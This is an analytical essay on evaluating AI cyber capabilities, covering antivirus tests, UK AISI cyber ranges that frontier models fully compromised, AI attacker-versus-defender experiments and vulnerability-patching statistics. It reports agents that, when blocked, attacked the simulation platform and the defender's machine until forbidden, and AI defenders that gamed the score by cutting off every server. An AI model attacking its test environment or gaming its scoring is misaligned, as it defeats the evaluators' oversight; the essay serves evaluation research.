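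AV-TEST (2026) tested version 1.37 of a security product on Windows 11 in May and June 2026, using 224 brand-new attacks and 11,772 samples of widespread malware discovered in the previous four weeks. The product stopped all of the new attacks, and the industry average was 99.9%. This result is opponent-indexed because it applies to one version of the product against the malware of those weeks. It gives little evidence of how the same version would do a year later without updates.

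Kan and colleagues left Drebin unchanged for four years while malware changed, whereas antivirus companies keep updating their products as malware authors change theirs. This explains how Drebin's performance could collapse while antivirus products score 99.9%. A high score on a current test therefore doesn't mean that malware has become easy to detect, because it also reflects the work that went into the updates.

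A fixed pass mark can still be useful in such a test. According to its *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026), AVLab raised the score a product needs for certification from 99% to 99.6% in January 2026. A product may now miss four samples in 1,000 instead of ten. Because the malware changes with every test, even the old mark would have required products to keep improving.

### What these tests miss and what they cost

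With scores this high, small tests can't distinguish good products from very good ones. If a product stops all 224 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, by the usual statistical rule for tests without failures. For a company that faces thousands of new attacks a year, the difference between 0.1% and 1.3% is large.

A more serious gap is malware made for a single target. AMTSO's *AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation Advanced In-the-Wild Malware 2026 Test Series* (2026), an entry in the antivirus testing industry's public register, says that AVLab's samples come from attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems that record whatever attacks them. Honeypots are good at collecting widespread malware, but an attacker who has written a program for one ministry or bank has no reason to send it to a decoy. Raff and Kapoor, who work for the security company CrowdStrike,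 say they know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching any shared service. Tests built on circulating malware therefore measure protection against the attacks ordinary users face much better than protection against those a well-funded attacker prepares for one victim.

Live tests sometimes find attacks that nobody was looking for, which a static collection of old samples can't do. While testing 20 home security products between February and May 2026, AV-Comparatives found malware on Fab.com, a platform that professionals and hobbyists use every day, and reported it to Epic Games.

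Keeping a malware detection test current requires continuous work. AV-TEST reports in *Test procedures* that its systems assess more than three million suspicious files, websites and emails a day, and that it runs thousands of tests a year. Its database of Windows malware grew from 920 million to 995 million samples between 2024 and 2025, according to AV-TEST, which works out at about 200,000 new samples a day. An AI developer that wanted to know whether malware written with its model could beat current defenses would need access to a similar collection and up-to-date security products, and would have to repeat the test whenever malware or defenses had changed enough to make the last result obsolete.

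## Simulated cyberattacks with and without a defender

Getting malware past an antivirus product is only one step in breaking into a company. The attacker also has to find a way into the network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches something valuable. This can take hours or days, and at any point the company's staff may notice and shut the attacker out. Researchers use cyber ranges to test whether an AI system can carry out a whole attack alone. These are simulated networks where people and programs can attack real software without harming anyone.

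### Why the defenders are usually missing

Researchers first relied on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player exploits a flaw to find hidden text called a flag. AI systems soon became good at them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in success rates from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore started building its own ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the old challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

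The new ranges had more realistic networks but were still static tests, because they had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that monitor, repair and respond during an attack. AISI noted in 2026 that its ranges at the time also lacked defensive software and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts.

Part of the reason is probably practical. Twelve attempts of 15 hours each would occupy a security team for 180 hours. A team that had seen the first attack would also be better prepared for the second, whereas every model faces the same test when there is no defender.

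AISI's best-known early range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

### The UK institute's hardest range

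AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and endpoint protection software monitors for malicious activity. AISI did not plant a route for models to find, as it had in earlier ranges.

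Each model started on an attack machine connected to the network, with no network passwords. Its goal was to take control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of the three OpenAI models tested succeeded in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical time and cost.

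| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Even so, Sol came out only in July, and by November a newer model was succeeding every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

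AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer. Now that two models succeed 100% of the time, the success rate can no longer show which is the better attacker, or whether the next model is better than either.

Several things made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. No person or AI system watched the network or responded to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked fixes released from September onward. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from attacks that start with access already gained.

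The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results therefore show what the model can do, but the public version may refuse a request for the same attack.

Other features of the test may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so it offered fewer ways to break in. Larger budgets or a human guiding the attack might also have improved the results. AISI calls its findings a floor for the models' abilities.

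AISI concludes that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, particularly the part of the definition covering new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This is reasonable if "hardened" describes how a network is set up, since experts had reviewed this one and the models had to find their own way through it. It is less convincing if a hardened network must also have staff who respond to intrusions, because the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. The router mistake also weakens the "end-to-end" part, since the models didn't have to break in from outside. OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6 Astra doesn't depend on this range, because it was based on other tests, including the escape from a hardened browser.

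### The same attack against an AI defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack several simulated networks, first with no defender and then with an AI agent defending, a comparison that AISI's ranges could not provide. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which sells security AI, and the rest work for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks. Both companies stand to gain if customers conclude that they need AI defenders.

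The first two networks had 6 and 30 computers, and each attack lasted up to an hour. On the smaller network, the attacker exploited a known flaw in the two web servers, stole login keys from them and used the keys to enter four databases, where the default password gave it full control. It captured all six flags in about half an hour. On the larger network, it captured 20 of 30 flags and never found the route to the ten databases.

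The researchers then tested three arrangements of defenders. In the simplest, one agent protected one computer on a route the attacker might use. In the second, every computer had its own agent, working without coordination with the others. In the third, one agent on a central management machine had full control of every computer. The costs in the table are for Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender.

| Defender | Flags captured, 6 computers | Flags captured, 30 computers | Cost of defending 30 computers |
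|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 | – |
| One agent on one computer | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the computer | About $2 |
| One agent on every computer | 0 | 0 | $63 |
| One central agent | 0 | 0 | $1.31 |

Protecting a single computer did little good because the attacker went around it. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, and the attacker used the same flaw in the other. On the large network, nine more web servers had that flaw. In one run with a defender, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender, so differences of a flag or two may be chance.

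The paper reports that these single-computer defenders protected 30% to 40% of the flags on the large network. But the attacker missed a third of that network's flags even without a defender, so a defender that did nothing would have scored 33%. The best of these defenders saved 2 of the 20 flags that the attacker could otherwise reach, or 10%. According to the introduction, the attacker's success also fell from 100% to zero on both networks, but on the large one it started at 67%.

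The fall to zero is still a large effect, but on the 30-computer network the defenders achieved it with firewall rules that made every server unreachable to customers as well as attackers. The test counted only captured flags, so defenders got a perfect score for cutting off the whole network.

### Slowed in one network, stopped in another

The team also used two networks from CYBER RANGES that were more complex and realistic. One imitated a technology company, and the other, a military training scenario, imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender got a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring tools. The attacker got little more than the addresses of some outward-facing machines.

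Besides Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers tried alias2-mini as a defender. This is a smaller model for organizations that can't send sensitive data to an outside AI company. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6.

| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Computers under the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
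| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None | About 48 h | All 15, and one more |
| Healthcare provider and agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

Without a defender, the attack on the technology company succeeded through default and reused passwords, without exploiting any software flaws. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended the network, it changed all the passwords for the Windows accounts and blocked the attacker's address after detecting thousands of attempts to guess passwords. But it left the default password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands, including the new passwords. The attacker logged in to that system, found an administrator's new password and used it to copy the password data for every account.

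The defender made the attack take three times as long but didn't prevent it. It's less clear whether the defender limited the damage, because the 11 computers in the table come from the more successful of two undefended attacks. In the other, some workstations crashed, and the attacker controlled only six computers after five hours, the same number as against the defender.

On the healthcare and government network, Claude Opus 4.6 used its head start to remove existing malware and add 17 firewall rules. It detected the attacker's scans after 32 minutes, and 16 minutes later it had blocked the attacker everywhere the attacker was active. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get around the block, and the researchers ended the run when the attacker stopped making progress.

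An attacker facing no defender needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over this network, so a run of under seven hours can't show that the defender would have held out as long. The first undefended session is a fairer comparison. The attacker took over three computers in just over four hours in that session, but none in nearly seven hours with Claude Opus 4.6 defending. The defender clearly delayed the attack and may have stopped it for good.

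### The weak attacker that could defend

alias2-mini defended networks about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, despite being a much weaker attacker. The two models lost almost the same number of flags when defending the 6- and 30-computer networks, and alias2-mini finished its first round of protective changes in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured no flags in any of eight networks on the same platform. In a separate 27-flag exercise, it captured one flag, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14.

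A likely explanation is that defending these networks took much less ingenuity than attacking them. A defender with administrator access can block connections and change settings without knowing which flaw the attacker will use, while the attacker has to find a flaw, exploit it and then work out what to do next. A regulator who judged alias2-mini by its attacks would have learned almost nothing about its value to a defender.

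Its perfect result on the healthcare and government network during those four and a half hours was mostly due to the network's existing protection, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, and concentrated on the internal network while the attack was happening at the edge. Anyone who compared only the final scores would have rated the two defenders as equal.

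alias2-mini failed to defend the technology company, which had no such protection. It detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and removed old malware that the larger model had left. But it changed none of the Windows passwords and left the monitoring system on its factory password. After an hour and 44 minutes, the attacker had copied the password data for every account.

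In the fourth hour, alias2-mini turned off password logins on its own machine without first setting up another way to log in, which locked it out for the rest of the exercise. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list this among the critical failures, although the attacker had already held the passwords for more than two hours. They also note that they wrote the defender's instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for alias2-mini. Better instructions might have helped, but alias2-mini's early detection of the attack was of little use because it didn't follow up.

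### When both sides attack and defend

The networks in these experiments had one attacker and one defender, and the defender could take servers offline without penalty. In the 2025 study *Cybersecurity AI*, two AI teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each team had one agent to protect its own computer and another to break into the opponent's. The study shares two researchers with *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and also involved Alias Robotics. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its services went down.

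There were 23 matches, so 46 teams. The study compared the share of teams that broke into the opponent's computer with the share that defended successfully, using three increasingly strict definitions of successful defense.

| Outcome | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's computer | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw in their own | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
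| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

Defenders did almost twice as well as attackers under the loosest definition of success, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. More than half of the defenders' success disappeared when a team also had to keep its services running. Attack and defense did not differ significantly under either of the stricter definitions.

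This doesn't show that the two were equally effective. By the strictest definition, attackers led 13 to 7, and 46 teams are too few to tell whether that lead was luck. If defense only means keeping intruders out, defenders succeeded on 33 of the 46 computers, or 72%, because 13 teams broke in. But some of those defenders had fixed nothing and faced an attacker that failed. The success rate of AI defense in the same 23 matches therefore ranges from 15% to 72%, depending on the definition.

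Twelve matches ended in draws, most often because neither team captured a flag and both kept everything running. Captured flags decided only three of the 11 matches with a winner. In the other eight, the winner had kept its services running more reliably. The matches were short and used a model from May 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to attacks that run for 15 hours. Careless defense is more likely to remain harmful, since alias2-mini locked itself out in much the same way a year later.

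### What an undefended test means for a real network

A network with a good security team is safer than AISI's result suggests, because a long attack gives the team many chances to notice it. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of detecting and stopping an attack in each hour. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would escape detection 45% of the time, compared with 11% for an attack lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra. Both models have a perfect score on the undefended range, but the newer one would be about four times as likely to succeed against this team.

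The real chance of detection probably varies from hour to hour, and it depends on how the attacker behaves. AISI gave the models only a goal, so they had no particular reason to avoid detection. A model that expected defenders might take more care to hide, which would lower its chance of being detected in any given hour but could also make the attack take longer. AISI's test can't show which effect would be larger.

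An exercise by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, showed how much defenders differ. Its staff attacked two real organizations in the same way at the same time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water company quickly detected and isolated the first intrusion, while a government organization failed to act on its alerts. *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026) adds that the water company's staff disconnected affected machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organization, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones, and the attackers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. CISA's team still gained control of the Windows domain at both organizations, the system that manages accounts and computers.

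A range without an active defender was a fair description of the government organization, and may even have overstated its security. CISA's team started there with default passwords on a web application, whereas Zero Energy followed many standard security practices and had no forgotten old systems. The NCSC described a similar problem in November, when it announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, but organizations that neglect the basics now have less room for error.

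A test with an AI defender can mislead in the opposite direction. The defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had a complete description of the network, control of every machine and half an hour to prepare for an attack they knew was coming. Real security teams rarely know when an attack will start, and may have to ask permission before they disconnect a server that colleagues are using. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a September warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company that saw the central agent stop every attack for $1.31 might expect the same result on its own network, but find that it can't give an AI agent that much control.

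Test defenders can also be worse than real ones. An experienced administrator would probably have changed the factory password on the monitoring system before the attacker could use it. The results against Claude Opus 4.6 apply to that model, with those instructions, in early 2026. A better defender might have protected the technology company.

### What to state about the defender

A result from a cyber range is an opponent-indexed measure only if the opponent is reported with it. For an AI defender, the report should give the model, its version and its instructions. For human defenders, it should give roughly how many there were, how experienced they were and whether they were on duty throughout. It should also state what the defender knew, what it could change and how long it had to prepare. The three tests differ so much on these points that their success rates are not directly comparable.

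| | AISI | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the two CYBER RANGES networks | *Cybersecurity AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Automatic protection only | Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Defender's head start | – | 30 minutes | None |
| Attacker's starting point | Unintended access to internal systems | Addresses of outward-facing machines | Opponent's address |
| Length of attack | Median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra | 4.7 to 12.2 hours with a defender | 15 minutes |
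| Effect of lost services on the score | – | None | Lost points |

The score should include whether the services a company needs keep working. A simple program could try to load the website and send an email every minute, and the report could give the share of attempts that worked next to the share of attacks that failed. The defenders that cut off all 30 computers would then have scored 100% on security and close to zero on service. Simulated users would also make the test more realistic, because the defender would have to distinguish their ordinary mistakes from an attack.

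The attacker's rules also matter. In early runs, attackers that *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes as blocked began to target the platform running the simulation and the defender's own machine, until the researchers forbade both. Attacking the platform is cheating, but a real intruder would attack the security team's computers. Forbidding that makes the defender's job easier, so readers need to know about the ban.

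Evaluators should also run the same attacker against the undefended network several times, each for as long as the defended runs. Otherwise a defender can get credit for protecting flags the attacker would never have found, or computers it would have reached only on the second day. Both problems affected the results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain useful as models improve, because attackers and defenders improve together. In the gap model, two sides that gain equally keep the same chance of winning, so such a test could return the same score for years while the danger to organizations with old defenses grew. Testers can avoid this problem by running each new attacker against no defender, last year's defender and the newest one. Suppose the attacker wins 100%, 60% and 20% of the time, respectively. A bank with the latest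 defenses could look at the 20% figure, while a clinic that hasn't updated its software could look at the other two.

To repeat the comparison next year, testers have to keep the old defender and the old network working. *Cybersecurity AI* ran its matches on Hack The Box, a commercial gaming platform that has since discontinued the game it used, so nobody can test a newer model in the same matches.

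## Finding software flaws and fixing them

In two of the simulated networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, the attacker got in through a known flaw in the web servers that nobody had fixed. Knowing about a flaw like this helps an attacker break in, but it also helps the software's maker correct the code. AI systems have become very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

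A regulator could set a fixed threshold at 85% on CyberGym, but a model's score wouldn't show whether it makes software safer. Whether a model at that level prevents break-ins or causes them depends on whether software makers use it before attackers do and their customers install the fixes. Attackers have started trying to use AI to exploit flaws before they are fixed. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google has identified with an exploit for an unknown flaw that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this.

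### The exposure window

How long a flaw leaves an organization open to attack depends on two times. The time to patch is how long the organization takes to have a fix installed, and the time to exploit is how long attackers take to have a working attack. Both run from the same day, usually the day the flaw becomes public. Then

exposure window = time to patch − time to exploit.

If the result is 10 days, attackers have 10 days in which the attack works. If it is negative, the fix was there first.

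Attackers often start working on a flaw when its fix is released, because they can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see what changed. Suppose they need 20 days to find the flaw and write an attack, while a company needs 30 days to test and install the fix. The company is then exposed for 10 days. If AI makes the attackers ten times as fast and the company twice as fast, the attackers need 2 days and the company needs 15, so the company is exposed for 13 days.

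| | Time to exploit | Time to patch | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Attackers ten times as fast, company twice as fast | 2 days | 15 days | 13 days |
| Both ten times as fast | 2 days | 3 days | 1 day |

In the second row, the company has halved its time to patch but is exposed for longer, because it saved 15 days and the attackers saved 18. If AI speeds up both sides by the same factor, the window of exposure shrinks.

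The window can be much longer when attackers find a flaw first, since nobody starts work on a fix until someone notices the attacks. A company with twice as many flaws to fix also has twice as many windows, and its staff may need longer to close each one.

### More flaws on record, and more attacks

Publicly known flaws get a number in a shared catalog called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

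These figures show that people are finding more flaws, but not that software has become more dangerous. Most of the flaws existed before anyone recorded them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also notes that more recorded flaws don't necessarily mean more risk. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks attacks on software flaws, says the total has grown partly because more organizations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers. The catalog also leaves out any flaw that an attacker has found and kept secret.

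Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the share at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share was about the same in November, when it amounted to 1,363 exploited flaws. Even at 1.9%, only about 900 of the flaws recorded in 2025 would have been exploited, so the number of exploited flaws probably rose although the share fell.

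Google's count is much lower but also rising. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), summarized by Greig (2026) in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled, from 5,045 to 10,740.

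Attackers don't seem to favor the flaws that AI finds. In VulnCheck's data, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI tools, or 1.3%, almost the same share as for flaws in general. However, many of these flaws were new, and attackers may still exploit them.

It is harder to say how much faster attacks have become. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But The Next Web notes that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, against 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, so the fall in the median doesn't come from a rush of attacks in the first month. According to Carrier Management (2026), the security company Recorded Future says the average time to exploit fell from 72 hours to 24. The two companies' figures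 can't both describe the typical exploited flaw, and Recorded Future's may cover only flaws that attackers went after immediately.

### Fixes that nobody has written

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a review of the ledger as of November 2 by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 were left. The ledger marked 217 of them as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the maintainers and had not yet reported the remaining 193.

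By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that only 15 fixes were added to the ledger between September and November, and calls the numbers damning.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws on the dashboard that accompanies the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, and that only 217 of these also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's count was 421 when Garrity checked it in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Maintainers therefore patched about 208 more flaws while the ledger gained 15, so fixing had not stalled.

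An older copy of the dashboard's figures, which Openwall (2026) quotes, makes it possible to see the trend since May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled while the backlog tripled. A critic and a supporter of the project could each accurately cite one of these figures.

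The size of the backlog doesn't show how dangerous it is. Outside security firms reviewed only 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, but more than half of the reports went to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analyzed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Where Garrity could compare severity ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

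Attackers had also exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. A flaw's details stay off the ledger until its disclosure period ends, so attackers can't use it to work through the backlog, but one with a similar model could find many of the same flaws. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic sells the model and VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

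The ledger covers only open-source software. When a company such as Microsoft uses Anthropic's models to find flaws in its own products, it fixes them itself, and those fixes don't appear in these totals.

### Fixes that nobody has installed

*Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in its October update. That is more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, the record year before 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026). Microsoft credits language models with finding so many flaws. Oracle's updates grew similarly, from 309 fixes in July 2025 to 1,449 a year later, according to *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (The Star, 2026).

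Attackers were already exploiting only one of the flaws Microsoft fixed in October, so the company seems to have fixed nearly all of them before attackers used them. This is good evidence that a well-funded software maker can use AI to find flaws and fix them. It doesn't show how many flaws remain or how many computers have the update. Companies often test updates before installing them because a fix can break other software, and Krebs reports that the huge updates are putting extra strain on the people who do the testing.

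A flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust shows how little time defenders may have to install a fix. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found the flaw, so in this case discovery helped the defenders first. Google saw a group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups within a week. A customer who installed the fix three days after disclosure was protected about a day before the first group's attacks, while one who took 90 days was exposed to them for about 86 days.

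These two customers are plausible. In June, CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws. According to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine, the credit-rating company Moody's found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

If the time to patch is 90 days, VulnCheck's medians give a window of minus 30 days in 2025 and plus 10 days in 2026. These estimates are crude because the two companies studied different sets of flaws and the difference between two medians isn't the median window. But they show how an organization can go from safe to exposed while patching as quickly as it did the year before.

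### What happens when both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that equal gains by attackers and defenders may not cancel out, although they do in the gap model. The paper models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both cases, growing investment by both sides favored the attacker at first and the defender later.

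In a simplified version of their argument about software, a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share x of them independently, and defenders fix whatever they find. That leaves attackers with an average of 100 × x × (1 − x) flaws they can use. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have nine, because defenders have missed most of the ones attackers found. At 50% they have 25. At 90% they have nine again, because defenders have fixed almost everything.

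The two sides are equally good at finding flaws throughout, so the capability gap stays at zero, yet the number of usable flaws almost triples and then falls. An opponent-indexed measure that compared only their skill at finding flaws would not show this change.

The fall depends on the defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they fix only a share f of them, attackers have 100 × x × (1 − f × x) usable flaws. That number peaks when x reaches 1/(2f). If f is half or less, x never gets past that point, so the number never falls.

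| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

So if defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, attackers keep gaining as both sides get better at searching. The last column uses the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had patched by November. That share is still growing, and many of the reports are recent, so the column shows what happens if fixing never catches up. But a flaw counts as patched once maintainers release a fix, even if no one has installed it.

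The figures for 2026 fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where more searching helps attackers. People found many more flaws, and Google's count of exploited ones rose too. Different searchers may also still be finding mostly different flaws. When the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws in September, Garrity found only 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If flaws were running out, other people should have found more of them first. This evidence is weak, because someone else may have found a flaw without having fixed it yet. The ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, but that doesn't show that flaws are running out. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings repeated Anthropic's other findings.

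Google's explanation for the rise in exploited flaws fits the model less well. Google thinks attackers are mainly using flaws that others have already disclosed, and that AI may help them compare software versions and read security announcements. In that case, the two searches aren't independent, because when defenders find and fix a flaw, the fix shows attackers where to look.

The model also treats the number of flaws as fixed, but programmers and AI systems keep writing new code. On the Linux news site LWN, the commenter wtarreau suspected that people are reporting bugs faster than anyone is writing them, so the current surge in reports could be clearing an old backlog. Another commenter, rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, found this plausible but added that the key is to check new code just as carefully before adding it.

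### Whom AI favors

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives three reasons why AI may come to favor attackers. Its *Tipping the Scales* (2025) accepts that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but doubts this will last.

The first reason is the cost of running the best models. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 per program and a hospital uses 300 programs. The hospital would pay $300,000 to search them all, while an attacker can pay $1,000 to search one and get in if it has a flaw. This disadvantage is much more serious for software that only one organization uses than for widely used software, whose maker can pay for one search that protects every customer.

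CNAS also expects AI to automate whole attacks. It notes that sophisticated attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which helps explain why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. When CNAS published its study in September 2025, AI systems had only a rudimentary ability to carry out a complex attack alone. Fourteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over AISI's undefended network in a median of 15.4 hours, which makes this part of CNAS's argument much stronger.

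The third reason is that defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do. An attacker whose tool fails on nine servers can still use the tenth, and may not care if the others crash. A company can't accept a security tool that takes down one server in ten. It has to test AI-written fixes and limit what AI agents may do, which makes patching slower. These precautions guard against failures like that of the AI defender that locked itself out of its own machine during a simulated attack.

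The case for defenders is mostly about the long run. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, predicts that software makers will eventually use AI to search for flaws while they write code, and that this will make code harder to exploit than ever. Makers can do this before they release a program, when outsiders can't yet examine it. Once they remove a flaw, attackers can't exploit it in that version, no matter how many there are or how good their models become.

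deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, also warns of a critical window of risk while defenders are still repairing existing software. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. New code could become very hard to attack while old code, which runs in most organizations, becomes much easier to attack. CNAS itself says that the outcome isn't predetermined and that governments and developers can influence it.

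The evidence on whether AI favors attackers or defenders is mixed so far. Microsoft's fixes suggest that a large software maker can stay ahead of attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. But the number of exploited flaws is rising, and many organizations take months to patch. A single verdict would hide the difference between those who install fixes quickly and those who don't.

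### A head start for defenders

A developer can also influence the outcome by choosing who gets a new model first. If defenders learn of a flaw h days before attackers can start looking for it, the exposure window shrinks by h days. In the example where both sides used AI but the attackers gained more from it, a head start of 13 days would close the window.

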